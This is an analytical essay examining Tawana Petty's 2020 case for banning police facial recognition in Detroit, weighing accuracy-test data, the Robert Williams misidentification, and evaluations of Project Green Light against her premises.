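# Tawana Petty's argument that defending Black lives requires banning facial recognition

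## What Petty argued in Wired in July 2020

In July 2020 the technology magazine Wired published "Defending Black Lives Means Banning Facial Recognition" by Tawana Petty, an organizer, poet and author from Detroit, where close to 80 percent of residents are Black. The news site Deadline Detroit reprinted the article as "Why Detroit must ban facial recognition". Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to suggest or confirm who the person is, and Detroit's police had used it since 2017. Petty argued that "you can't end police violence without ending police surveillance" and that a ban on facial recognition should come first.

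At the time, Petty directed the data justice programme of the Detroit Community Technology Project, which teaches residents about digital technology and helps them build their own. Petty also co-led Our Data Bodies, a five-person team that studies how governments and companies collect people's information. The team's *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018) drew on nearly 135 in-depth interviews in marginalized neighbourhoods of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. It connected data collection with lost benefits, insecure housing, missed jobs and policing. Interviewees said they wanted privacy, and also wanted other people to see and hear them as whole human beings. In Wired, Petty used this research to show that Detroiters already felt watched before the city expanded its cameras. The interviews are good evidence of that feeling, but they cannot show how often the software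 errs or whether cameras prevent crime, which the team did not set out to measure.

After the article appeared, Petty became national organizing director of Data for Black Lives, a movement of activists, organizers and mathematicians. She later became director of policy and advocacy at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI systems.

The article came out during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. VentureBeat's *Detroit's fight over policing and facial recognition is a microcosm* (2020) shows how quickly events moved. On 24 June, Boston's city council banned facial recognition, and the New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after the software wrongly matched his image to another person's. The next day, members of Congress introduced a bill against the technology. IBM,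 Amazon and Microsoft had already promised, to varying degrees, not to sell it to police.

Detroit's contract with its software supplier, DataWorks Plus, was due to expire on 24 July. A proposal to extend it for $219,934.50 had appeared on the city council's agenda for 16 June, then disappeared. According to Biometric Update's *DataWorks face biometrics police contract extension on hold as Detroit residents protest*, residents drove a caravan of 40 vehicles past the homes of three council members. In Fight for the Future's *Local and national civil rights groups call on Detroit City Council* (2020), a joint appeal against renewal, Petty said that "surveillance and safety are opposites".

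### How police search for a face

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), which took effect that September, contained the rules Detroit's officers worked under in July 2020. A search begins with a still image of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a shop's camera. The investigator sends it to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit with the incident number and the type of crime, which must be a serious violent offence or a first-degree home invasion. An examiner there compares the still with police photographs. If that search is not enough, a supervisor may approve a request to the Michigan State Police to search the state's database. In 2017 the supplier counted 8 million criminal photos and 32 million photos from driver's licence records in that database.

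The software scores how closely the suspect's face resembles each stored face and returns a ranked list of similar-looking people, called a candidate list. The list can have a top entry even when the suspect has no photo in the database. The examiner must therefore judge whether anyone on it could be the suspect, and a second examiner and a supervisor must agree in writing. The unit sends back an investigative lead only after they agree. A lead is a possible suspect whom police must check against other evidence before an arrest, and the detective is supposed to look for that evidence independently of the search.

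Mistakes can happen at any of these points. Poor image quality raises the software's error rate, as the Detroit Police Department (2024) warns in its disclaimer. An examiner can also choose the wrong face from the list, and a detective can treat a lead as proof. Misidentification, or naming the wrong person as a suspect, may come from a false match, human error or both.

A live facial recognition scan starts from everybody who walks past a camera, whereas a search of a still image starts from a crime and one unknown face. The software compares each passing face with stored photos, or with a watchlist of people whom police want to find, and alerts officers to any match. *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context* (Urban, Yesh-Brochstein and colleagues, 2019), a report on which Petty was one of four researchers, found that Detroit had asked for software able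 to handle at least 100 live feeds at once. Project Green Light, begun in 2016, could supply those feeds because it gives police live video from cameras at participating businesses and other sites. The September 2019 policy nevertheless allowed officers to search only still images, and forbade them to use facial recognition on live streams, recorded video or mobile devices.

Petty claimed that Detroiters live in a "perpetual lineup" in which algorithms analyse their faces everywhere they go. Police rules in July 2020 did not allow that, and Petty gave no evidence that officers were breaking them. The phrase better describes the database of faces that the software compared with a suspect's. Anyone with a Michigan driver's licence could be in it, even if they had never been in trouble with the police.

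### The argument, step by step

Petty wrote a polemic and did not number its steps. Set out in order, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Facial recognition errs more often on Black faces than on white ones.
2. Its errors expose innocent Black people to dangerous encounters with police.
3. Surveillance is the foundation of modern policing, and its history is racist.
4. Detroit's surveillance cameras have done little or nothing to reduce crime.
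5. The money would do more for safety if the city spent it on neighbourhoods.
6. Therefore governments should ban facial recognition.

As evidence that error rates differ between groups, Petty cited "numerous studies" and the Detroit police chief's admission that the software was wrong up to 96 percent of the time, though that figure does not compare Black and white people. To show the danger of an error, she cited Williams's arrest and observed that a man who resisted such an unjust arrest might not have survived it. If encounters with police are riskier for Black people, the same rate of false matches will do them more harm. Equal error rates would therefore address the software's bias but not the danger of a mistaken arrest like Williams's, which would end only if the software stopped making errors or police stopped arresting people because of them.

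Petty's remaining premises would hold even if facial recognition were perfectly accurate. She traced surveillance back to slavery, citing the branding of enslaved people and the eighteenth-century lantern laws, which made enslaved people carry a light after dark when no white person was with them. Those laws were oppressive even when the lantern identified its bearer correctly. This history explains why many Black residents distrust official assurances, but it cannot by itself show what Detroit's police do now. Petty's present-day example was the pandemic. Officials had justified Project Green Light as a defence against violent crime, but the city had used it to ticket people for breaking shelter-in-place orders, with penalties of up to $1,000 or six months in jail. Petty did not claim that facial recognition had identified any of the people ticketed.

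The premise about crime has a similar gap. Petty wrote that homicides and shootings had stayed high since Project Green Light began, which, if true, is evidence against the cameras as a deterrent. But police use face searches to identify suspects after a crime, and the searches could help solve cases even if they deter no one. The crime figures therefore do not show whether face searches are useful, and the article gives no figures on cases solved.

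Petty also argued that better street lighting makes people safer at much lower cost and without racial bias, and that investing in neighbourhoods would address the conditions that lead to crime. This is a good reason for a city with limited money to decline a contract, but a weaker reason to ban the technology by law, because police may be able to use it without buying it. Detroit's policy, for example, already let officers ask the state police to run a search.

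Petty ties these general objections to facial recognition in particular by remarking that the software allows police to "weaponize" surveillance cameras. An officer trying to identify someone in a recording can use it to search millions of photographs instead of having to find somebody who recognizes the face. On this view, greater accuracy makes the tool more dangerous because it makes the police more powerful.

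Petty's argument also depends on a claim she did not state, that no conditions on police use would be enough. She called facial recognition "uniquely dangerous" but did not explain why strict limits must fail. Other campaigners supplied the missing claim. Sandy Fulton of the media advocacy group Free Press wrote in the June appeal that no regulations could sufficiently account for the threat. In Fight for the Future's *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), the group's deputy director, Evan Greer, compared the technology to nuclear and biological weapons and called for its abolition.

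### Earlier versions in Detroit

Much of this reasoning was a year old. The June 2019 report that Petty worked on ended by presenting the city with a choice between more surveillance and more investment in residents. That August, Riverwise, a Detroit quarterly that Petty had co-founded, published its *Special Surveillance Issue* (2019). The issue's theme, "Detroiters Want To Be Seen, Not Watched", came from Our Data Bodies, and Petty's Wired article repeats the phrase almost word for word.

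The issue opens with an unsigned editorial in the name of the magazine's editorial board. The board compared Project Green Light with the lantern laws, proposed that businesses give the money to clinics or job training instead, and called for a ban. It also addressed a reply that Petty's article does not, that engineers could remove the bias through a technical fix, meaning an improvement to the software, its training data or its settings. The board answered that even with "fixed" algorithms "the technology would work against us", because it would still invade privacy, undermine due process and give the government a new means of control. The board also objected to the fix itself. To make the software better at recognizing people of colour, developers must collect more images of their faces, which the board saw as an experiment on a city of nearly 700,000 people.

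Detroit's mayor, Mike Duggan, promised not to use facial recognition on live video, but that did not reassure the board either. It held that searching still images raises the same legal and ethical questions, though it conceded that live scanning works differently and can lead to immediate pursuit.

Petty was on the editorial staff with Shea Howell and Gloria House, under the managing editor Eric T. Campbell, so the sentence about fixed algorithms cannot be attributed to Petty alone. But a statement in Petty's own name from the same month supports the same view. In *Civil Rights Coalition Opposes Facial Recognition Technology*, the American Civil Liberties Union's announcement of a letter from twelve local groups, Petty warned that "every Michigander" could lose rights to privacy and due process. That danger extends to white residents, so it cannot come only from software that errs more often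 on Black faces.

### What Petty asked for

A ban here means a law that forbids police or government to use facial recognition, with no end date. A moratorium halts its use until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Use rules are laws, policies or settlements that permit facial recognition under conditions, as Detroit's 2019 police policy did. Two bills on police use were before Michigan's legislature in 2019. Senate Bill 342 would have banned it, and House Bill 4810 would have suspended it for five years. A petition in the Riverwise issue, signed by the Detroit Community Technology Project and others, asked legislators to pass both.

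Petty's article contains a similar mixture.

| Demand | Who would act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to renew the $1.2 million facial recognition contract | Detroit's mayor and city council | Ends the city's purchase of one product |
| Abolish Project Green Light | Detroit's mayor and city council | Ends the camera programme, with or without facial recognition |
| Pass the Community Input Over Government Surveillance Ordinance | Detroit's mayor and city council | Use rule: police need approval before they buy or use surveillance technology |
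| Enact local bans, as Oakland and Boston had done | Every US city | Ban |
| Pass the federal bill introduced in June 2020 | Congress | Halt on federal use until Congress authorizes it; pressure on states and cities to follow |

Urban and colleagues had put the original 2017 contract at a little over $1.04 million. The higher figure may come from the proposed extension, which would have brought the total to about $1.26 million.

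Petty wrote that the federal bill would "effectively ban" police and government use of facial recognition across the country, which is stronger than the bill's text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020), federal agencies could not use facial recognition unless Congress passed a law that specifically authorized it. States and cities could keep using the software, but they would lose certain law enforcement grants unless they adopted similar restrictions. Fight for the Future called the bill a ban because it had no time limit. The bill's sponsors called it a moratorium, which is more accurate because a later act of Congress could lift the halt.

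Of the article's demands, the surveillance ordinance is the least consistent with its title. Petty described the ordinance as requiring approval from both the council and the public. Under the version that Detroit eventually passed, City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021), the public gets a hearing but the council decides. The council may approve a new technology if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil rights and that no community will suffer a disparate impact, according to the City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025). The council could therefore approve facial recognition if it made those findings.

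Petty could consistently support both a ban on facial recognition, which police already had, and oversight of tools they might want next, such as drones. But if surveillance itself is the foundation of racist policing, it is not obvious why a council vote should be enough to legitimize the next tool. Petty did not say how to decide which tools to ban and which to allow with oversight.

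## Misidentification, accuracy gaps and the limits of a technical fix

Petty's first premise was that facial recognition makes more mistakes on Black faces than on white ones. Tests of the software largely support this, but the most striking figure in the Wired article did not come from a test.

### The 96 percent claim

On 29 June 2020, five days after the news of Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, told a public meeting that if officers relied on the software alone, "we would not solve the case 95-97 percent of the time" (Vice, 2020). He went on, "I would say 96 percent of the time it would misidentify," and added that relying on it alone would break the department's policy.

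Petty's phrase, wrong "up to 96 percent of the time", is close to what Craig said. Craig was estimating how often the software would fail to solve a case if nobody checked its results. His number is not a false-match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as one person. To measure that rate, testers need many photographs of people whose identities they already know. Craig cited no such test, and a manager at DataWorks Plus told Vice that the company kept no statistics on accuracy in real use.

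That figure would be high even with good software. According to the DataWorks manager, a search returns hundreds of candidates, at most one of whom is the culprit. If the database has no photo of the suspect, every candidate is the wrong person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, puts the false alarm rate of such searches at 100 percent in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), because police have traditionally set the software to return a fixed number of faces, however weak the resemblance. Craig's estimate could therefore reflect poor software, poor images or suspects missing from the database, and the estimate alone does not show which.

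Vice also reported a remark that is better evidence about Detroit. Captain Aric Tosqui said that police had used the technology in 185 cases, and that in most of them the detective reported that the match was not useful. A match can be useless without being false, for example if police already know the suspect's name. Still, the remark is hard to reconcile with Craig's *Statement of Chief James Craig, Detroit Police Department* (2020), written for a congressional hearing that January. Craig said that analysts forwarded only about 30 percent of leads, and that this ensured investigators were pursuing "actual matches to suspects".

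### What the accuracy tests measured

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study of bias in face software. It tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. These error rates do not measure how often a police search goes wrong, because guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them.

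*Gender Shades* also offers some support for a technical fix. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, reports in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) that Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data.

In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested how accurately 189 algorithms from 99 developers identified people, using about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. When the researchers searched a database of US police photographs, false matches were most common for Black women. The gap varied greatly between algorithms and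 was very small for some of the most accurate. Petty therefore had good evidence in 2020 that accuracy gaps were common, but not that every product had one.

More recent tests show the same pattern. The first four figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NIST test data from March 2025, and the last comes from NIST's December 2025 explanation of its tests. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race.

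| Groups compared | Algorithm | Ratio of false-match rates |
|---|---|---|
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | Most accurate overall | 17 to 1 |
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | Average of the ten most accurate | 23 to 1 |
| Women and men | Average of the ten most accurate | 4.6 to 1 |
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | Most accurate overall | 358 to 1 |
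| West African and Eastern European women, in database searches, adjusted for group size | Two examples | About 4 to 1 and 60 to 1 |

The ratio of 358 is the least reliable. It means that false matches rose from about one in 15,000 comparisons to about one in 50. But NIST has fewer photographs of such narrow groups, and dividing one uncertain rate by another increases the uncertainty. Cameras and labelling errors may also differ between countries, and people born in West Africa are an imperfect substitute for Black Americans. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds a racial gap of only about 1.5 to 1. That would be much smaller than the gaps in the NIST figures, but it is a vendor's private estimate, and the Federation gives no supporting data.

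Some algorithms had only small gaps in NIST's own tests. In one algorithm's database searches, no group had a false alarm rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. Another algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. The Federation of American Scientists found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps by race, sex and age over successive versions, while SenseTime's had widened. A buyer who picks the algorithm with the fewest errors overall may therefore not get the one with the smallest gap.

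The ratios also don't measure how common errors are. In a 2025 test on a database of 1.6 million police photographs, the best algorithm raised a false alarm in about one search in 300 and missed the right person in about one in 2,000. If police searches worked this well, even a large accuracy gap would produce few misidentifications.

### From the laboratory to a police search

Police searches are harder than NIST's tests, partly because the images are worse. NIST uses portraits like those on visas, taken with a dedicated camera and good lighting. When testers replaced police portraits with pictures from an airport-style kiosk, the best algorithm's miss rate rose from about one in 500 to one in 30, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A still from a shop's camera can be much worse than a kiosk picture. No large collection of such stills records each person's identity and demographic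 group, so nobody can measure the accuracy gap in real investigations as confidently as in NIST's tests.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) imitated poor police images by generating artificial faces and degrading them with blur, low resolution and changes in brightness, contrast and pose. The software missed more correct matches as the images got worse, while false matches were most frequent near the original quality. Both kinds of error were more common for women and Black people, and most common for Black women. Results from artificial faces may not hold for real ones, but they suggest that a bad image mainly makes the software overlook the right person.

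Even so, a search that misses the culprit can still return a full list of innocent people. Very small images can also cause false matches directly. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST scientist Grother showed a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels that received a high similarity score against a different person's photograph. Poor images may widen or narrow the accuracy gap depending on the algorithm, and NIST considers the question unsettled.

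The size of the database matters too, because a larger one is likelier to contain a lookalike. To a first approximation, the expected number of false matches in a search is

*number of photographs × false-match rate per comparison*.

In March 2026, the best algorithm missed one true match in 500 when comparing police portraits with false matches limited to one per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of Michigan's 8 million criminal photographs would produce about eight false matches. The number could be lower, because men are rarely mistaken for women and some algorithms keep false matches steady as the database grows. But an error rate that seems negligible for unlocking a phone may still matter in a search of millions of photographs.

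In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested how lookalikes found by facial recognition software affect witnesses. Participants studied photographs of a "culprit" and then tried to pick him out of a line-up of six. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the culprit with the most similar other man the software could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five men were the same each time and resembled the culprit less closely. As the database grew, participants became more likely to choose the wrong man and more confident that they were right. All the faces belonged to Black men, so the experiment could not measure an accuracy gap between racial groups. It does show that a witness may not be an independent check on the software, which selected the suspect because he looks like the culprit.

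Police may be using much older software than what NIST is testing. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, while two from 2014 failed. Detroit signed its original contract in 2017. Unless a department knows which algorithm and version it runs, it cannot use the latest results to judge how accurate its own searches are.

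### Why Petty thought technical fixes were not enough

Petty did not expect better software to solve the problem. "There are human biases there, human error," she said in a 2020 interview for Science Friday's *Seeking Algorithmic Justice In Policing AI*, adding that many people look similar. She also called the technology "very inaccurate on darker skin tones, particularly women and also children". NIST's results support the comparison, since false matches are more common among women and the very young. However, leading algorithms are no longer "very inaccurate" on good photographs.

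Her point about lookalikes has held up better. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches arise mainly because two people have similar faces, and occur even in perfect images. Better training data can teach an algorithm to distinguish people it used to confuse, but some, such as identical twins, will remain hard to tell apart.

In a 2024 interview with Wildgen, in *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, Petty extended the objection to the people who make and use the software. She argued that developers and police must account for "human cognitive biases" as well as statistical ones, and that discrimination can enter at every stage of research, design, development and use. A developer can therefore equalize the error rates without changing whom police choose to search for or how readily a detective believes the result.

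Craig acknowledged in testimony to Congress that algorithms needed to improve, especially on people of colour, but considered a ban the wrong solution. He relied instead on Detroit's rule that three people must approve each lead. He compared the software to an officer looking through police photographs with a sketch in hand, who can also pick the wrong person. The software may even do better than the officer. Grother judges it far superior to people at recognizing strangers, and expects a search with a recent leading algorithm to succeed if the image is reasonably good and the database has a photograph of the person that is not too old. Under a ban, police would have to rely on witnesses and their own eyes, which are also fallible. On this view, a department that buys a good algorithm, rejects bad images and trains its reviewers can prevent most misidentifications and keep a useful tool.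 One commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists thinks that "it is stunningly easy to build protocols" that would largely remove the risk of discrimination.

The Federation doubts that human review is such an easy fix. People also fail on the difficult images that software tends to get wrong. Most people are worse at recognizing faces of other races than of their own, so a human reviewer can introduce the same kind of bias. Reviewers may also trust the computer too much. In some experiments, adding a person's judgement to the algorithm's made the result less accurate.

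Studies have found that trained examiners also make mistakes. In one that Argueta and colleagues review, professionals compared a photograph with the eight most similar faces from a database of over a million, and chose correctly only about 70 percent of the time. Longer lists led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones. Better software did not necessarily help, because it filled the list with closer lookalikes and examiners then made more mistakes. These experiments used older software or particular groups of examiners, so they do not give an error rate for Detroit. But they seriously weaken Craig's claim that three approvals keep false matches away from investigators, because all three people judge the same two faces.

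Evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a phone record or a confirmed alibi, can clear a lookalike however strong the resemblance. A rule requiring such evidence before an arrest could prevent harm that neither software nor examiners would catch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends such rules, along with minimum standards for images and audits of searches. It also warns that New York's police arrested the wrong man despite a detailed protocol. It concludes that developers can reduce the accuracy gap in the near term but not eliminate it, and that governments should decide which uses of the technology are unacceptable. These might include some kinds of policing, but the Federation does not call for a ban on all police use.

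None of this answers Petty's remaining objection, that surveillance is harmful in itself. The 2019 Riverwise editorial made the same objection to "fixed" algorithms, and in 2024 Petty told Wildgen that conflating safety with surveillance leaves human dignity "always at risk". The Federation deliberately leaves privacy and mass surveillance out of its analysis. Neither tests of the software nor its errors can settle whether Petty is right about them.

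### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Even the part of the argument about errors does not depend entirely on an accuracy gap. NIST explains that the number of false matches in a group depends on how often police search for people in that group and how many of its members are in the database, as well as on the algorithm.

A hypothetical city has 480,000 Black residents and 120,000 others. Its police run 1,000 facial recognition searches in a year, 950 of them for Black suspects. In each group, one percent of searches misidentify the suspect as someone else from that group.

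| | Black residents | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 950 | 50 |
| Misidentifications at a 1% error rate | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Per 100,000 residents | 1.98 | 0.42 |
| Misidentifications at a 0.1% error rate | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Per 100,000 residents | 0.198 | 0.042 |

Even with no accuracy gap, a Black resident here is 4.75 times as likely as another resident to be misidentified. If the error rate were twice as high in searches for Black suspects, the ratio would double to 9.5.

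If better software and more careful reviewers cut the error rate to 0.1 percent for everyone, misidentifications would fall from ten a year to one. Most of the people spared would be Black, but the ratio would still be 4.75. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether someone cares more about how many people police wrongly accuse or about how the risk is shared.

The example does not show whether the unequal search rate is unjust. Police might search for more Black suspects because the crimes they investigate have more Black suspects, or because they watch Black neighbourhoods more closely than safety requires. The error rates would be the same in either case.

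## Project Green Light and the charge of over-policing

Over-policing means giving a group or area more police attention than its safety requires. To show that this happens in Detroit, Petty needs evidence that police watch Black residents unusually closely and that this surveillance does little to protect them. Project Green Light is her main example of both.

### How the programme works

Detroit's police began Project Green Light in January 2016 at eight gas stations, after their analysts had found that shootings and robberies clustered around gas stations, bars and convenience stores. According to *Project Greenlight Detroit*, a Michigan State University evaluation (Circo, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), an owner spends an estimated $4,000 to $6,000 on high-quality cameras, pays a monthly fee, and puts up signs and a flashing green light. In return, police give priority to the site's 911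 calls and make a point of driving past. Police estimated that they made over 40,000 such visits a year. But a theft at a participating shop does not take priority over a shooting elsewhere, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations.

The video goes to the Real Time Crime Center at police headquarters, where officers and analysts monitor it around the clock. When a 911 call comes from a participating site, an analyst can check its cameras and tell the responding officers what is happening.

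Project Green Light cameras have no facial recognition built in. Detroit bought that software separately in 2017, and officers can run a still image from any source through it. In the first part of 2021, 29 of the images they searched came from Green Light cameras and 25 from social media, according to BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition*.

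The programme grew quickly, reaching over 700 sites by November 2020. A quarter of these were service organizations such as churches, and 13 percent were apartment complexes and other housing. Roennecke, in *Stopping the Green Light*, counted 837 sites in October 2022, and NCJA's *NIJ finds no effects in study of evidence on Ceasefire Detroit* reports more than 850. The City of Detroit (2025) was still promoting the programme as a way to reduce violence. The programme has continued even though the city stopped paying for face searches. Police told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that they had paid no facial recognition vendor since 2022 and could ask the state police to run searches.

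Businesses buy the cameras, but taxpayers also contribute. In a presentation to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, the lawyer Eric Williams (2024) disputed a statement from a recent board meeting that the city was "not paying for Project Greenlight". He cited $7.5 million to expand the crime centre in 2016 and $4 million for more centres in 2019.

Riverwise's editorial board objected that priority response gives paying businesses extra police service and leaves other Detroiters with less. That complaint about too little policing is in tension with a charge of over-policing. Most of the owners Circo and colleagues interviewed said police came faster after their businesses joined.

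### Being seen and being watched

For Petty, surveillance can be over-policing even if it never leads to an arrest. In her 2024 interview with Wildgen, she described life in a "perpetual line-up" as "hoping that you aren't the next Black person to be picked up" for somebody else's crime. The phrase describes a fear that people can have without police scanning every face, but it does not show how often police run facial recognition searches. In 2021 the Detroit Police Department said it had used the technology in 0.9 percent of serious violent incidents that year.

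The slogan "seen, not watched" contrasts a camera operator looking for wrongdoing among strangers with a neighbour who may notice that someone needs help. Riverwise thanked Detroiters who wanted to address crime "not by watching each other, but by watching out for each other". A local campaign called Green Chairs, Not Green Lights likewise asks residents to build community from their front porches. But neighbours can also identify suspects. Victoria Camille, a police commissioner, told BridgeDetroit that "we're all walking facial recognition" where police have good relationships with residents.

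The pandemic tickets are Petty's best example of being watched without being helped. The city issued them when, by Petty's account, nearly half of Detroiters had lost their jobs. The city council had twice asked police for details, including dollar amounts, but had received no answer by the time Petty wrote. The tickets show that a city can use cameras meant for violent crime for other purposes. But they cannot show that police singled out Black residents without data on how many were issued, or on the race and neighbourhood of the people who received them.

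Petty's comparison with lantern laws has a scholarly basis in Simone Browne's *Dark Matters*, a 2015 history of the surveillance of Black people. Browne treats the lantern as an early surveillance technology because it made enslaved people visible to anyone who might want to stop them. She discusses the law New York City passed in 1713, which applied to enslaved Black and Indigenous people over the age of 14. That date supports Petty's placement of the laws in the eighteenth century. The Riverwise editorial placed them in the 1800s and wrongly described them as applying when a white person was present, rather than absent.

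Officials justified both the lantern law and Project Green Light as safety measures, and both make people easier to identify in the city at night. But the lantern law applied to specific groups and punished them for going out without a light, whereas Green Light cameras film everyone who comes to a site, whatever their race, and the owner has usually chosen to install them. The comparison shows that a government can use visibility to control people, but Petty would need evidence about whom police single out to show that Detroit does so by race.

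### Whose faces police searched

In a 2021 blog post about a proposed city charter, Data for Black Lives' Detroit hub wrote that police had "used facial recognition on Black people 100% of the time". The post, published under the hub's name rather than Petty's, cited the weekly reports that police must give the Board of Police Commissioners.

Those reports list the race of the person in each probe photo, the image police submit for a search. The table draws on the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2020), BridgeDetroit's count for 2021, and the department's reports for 2025 and 2026.

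| Period | Probe photos or searches | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, to 13 December | 115 | 112 | 1 "other", 2 unknown |
| 2021, first part | 69 | 68 | 1 white |
| 2025, to 28 December | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2026, to 29 March | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hub exaggerated slightly. The share was 97 percent in 2020 and 99 percent in early 2021, though it reached 100 percent in some shorter periods, such as the last quarter of 2020. Men appeared in 106 of the 115 photos from 2020.

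Detroit's population is about 78 percent Black, according to census figures Roennecke cites. If the photos police searched in 2020 had matched the city's racial makeup, about 90 of the 115 would have shown Black people, rather than 112. But police search for suspects in violent crimes, whose racial makeup may differ from the city's. A better comparison would use victims' and witnesses' descriptions of suspects, which the weekly reports do not include.

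Court records are the nearest substitute. Circo and colleagues recorded the race of 693 people charged with robberies or nonfatal shootings from 2017 and 2018, and 93 percent were Black. At that rate, about 107 of the 115 photos would have shown Black people, so most of the difference between the searches and the population disappears. However, defendants are people whom police managed to arrest. If police watch Black neighbourhoods too closely, the court records will reflect that as well. The search figures are compatible with over-policing but do not establish it, though they do establish that almost all the risk of a misidentification falls on Black people.

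Research across US cities is also divided. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), by Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues, found that police use of the software was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by an overlapping team, followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It found that rates of serious violence and homicide fell after police adopted the software, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

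The later study can better isolate the software's effect because it compares cities before and after adoption. But cities that buy facial recognition may expand other kinds of policing at the same time. The Detroit Police Department's *Annual Report on Facial Recognition, 2021* (2022) counted 95 searches that produced a possible match and 44 that did not. So few searches could hardly change a large city's arrest or crime rate by themselves, which is a reason for caution about both results.

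### What happened to crime

Petty wrote that Detroit's surveillance programmes had "shown little to no impact on crime". In two later published studies, which CrimeSolutions summarizes, Giovanni Circo, Edmund McGarrell and colleagues found that Project Green Light had no statistically significant effect on violent crime or on disorder, such as public drunkenness and minor assaults. The 2021 study matched 87 businesses that joined in 2016 with 201 similar businesses that had not, and counted crimes within 200 feet of each from 2015 to 2017. The 2023 study compared changes in crime at 560 addresses that joined between 2017 and 2019 with changes at 1,172 addresses outside the programme.

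The 2020 Michigan State evaluation covered more outcomes. The table combines its results with those of the two later studies. Police "clear" a case when they make an arrest, or when they have enough evidence for one but something such as the suspect's death prevents it.

| Outcome | Result at Green Light sites |
|---|---|
| Violent crime | No significant effect |
| Disorder | No significant effect in the two studies; reports rose in the 2020 evaluation |
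| Property crime | Fell in the first year in the 2021 study; reports rose in the 2020 evaluation |
| Carjackings | Down 46% from 2017 to 2019, about twice the fall elsewhere |
| Carjackings cleared | 38%, against 19% elsewhere |
| Robberies cleared | 15%, against 11% elsewhere |
| Nonfatal shootings cleared | 30%, against 24% elsewhere; may be chance |
| Homicides cleared | 5 of 11, against 42% elsewhere; may be chance |

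Petty was broadly right about violent crime, but the evidence on property crime is less settled. Fox 2 Detroit's *‘No effect’* reported a 27 percent reduction after the first year, though CrimeSolutions now considers the evidence insufficient for a rating.

The fall in carjackings is the best evidence that the cameras deter crime. James Craig, then police chief, said "the results are there" and pointed to a 39 percent drop in the programme's first year, according to Gov1's *Study*. But McGarrell told Gov1 that it was very difficult to say which programme was responsible, because Detroit was also running Ceasefire, which targets groups involved in gun violence.

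Petty's claim that homicides and shootings "remained high" needs a similar qualification. Fatal shootings fell only slightly, from 241 in 2015 to 228 in 2019, but nonfatal shootings fell by about a quarter, from 1,039 to 767. That decline began before Project Green Light, so it does not prove that the cameras worked.

The 2021 study also contains the most direct evidence of extra policing. Calls from the public stayed similar at Green Light businesses and the matched businesses, but officer-initiated calls rose only at Green Light businesses. This casts some doubt on Circo and colleagues' explanation that reported disorder and property crime rose because owners had become more willing to call the police. Some of the increase may have come from officers looking harder. The study matched businesses partly by the share of Black residents nearby, so the neighbourhood's racial make-up is unlikely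 to explain the difference in officer-initiated calls.

More police activity with no measurable reduction in violence comes close to the definition of over-policing. Yet owners had asked for those patrols, and the programme may have helped in ways that violent crime figures don't measure. When police called in specialists to retrieve video from a Green Light site, they cleared 18 percent of violent crimes, compared with 12 percent when they did not. The specialists go where useful video is likely to exist, so those cases may have been easier to solve anyway. Even so, video probably helps detectives, which is a good argument against Petty's demand to abolish Project Green Light. It is a weak argument against a ban on facial recognition, because police could still use the recordings.

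### Why some Detroiters want the cameras

Moussa Bazzi, a gas station owner who was among the first to join, told Fox 2 Detroit that "the smash and grabs stopped" after the cameras went up. The owners Circo and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that the cameras deterred crime, especially in car parks, and said that customers and staff felt safer. Circo and colleagues also took the programme's growth as a sign of success, since owners had to pay to join and few left.

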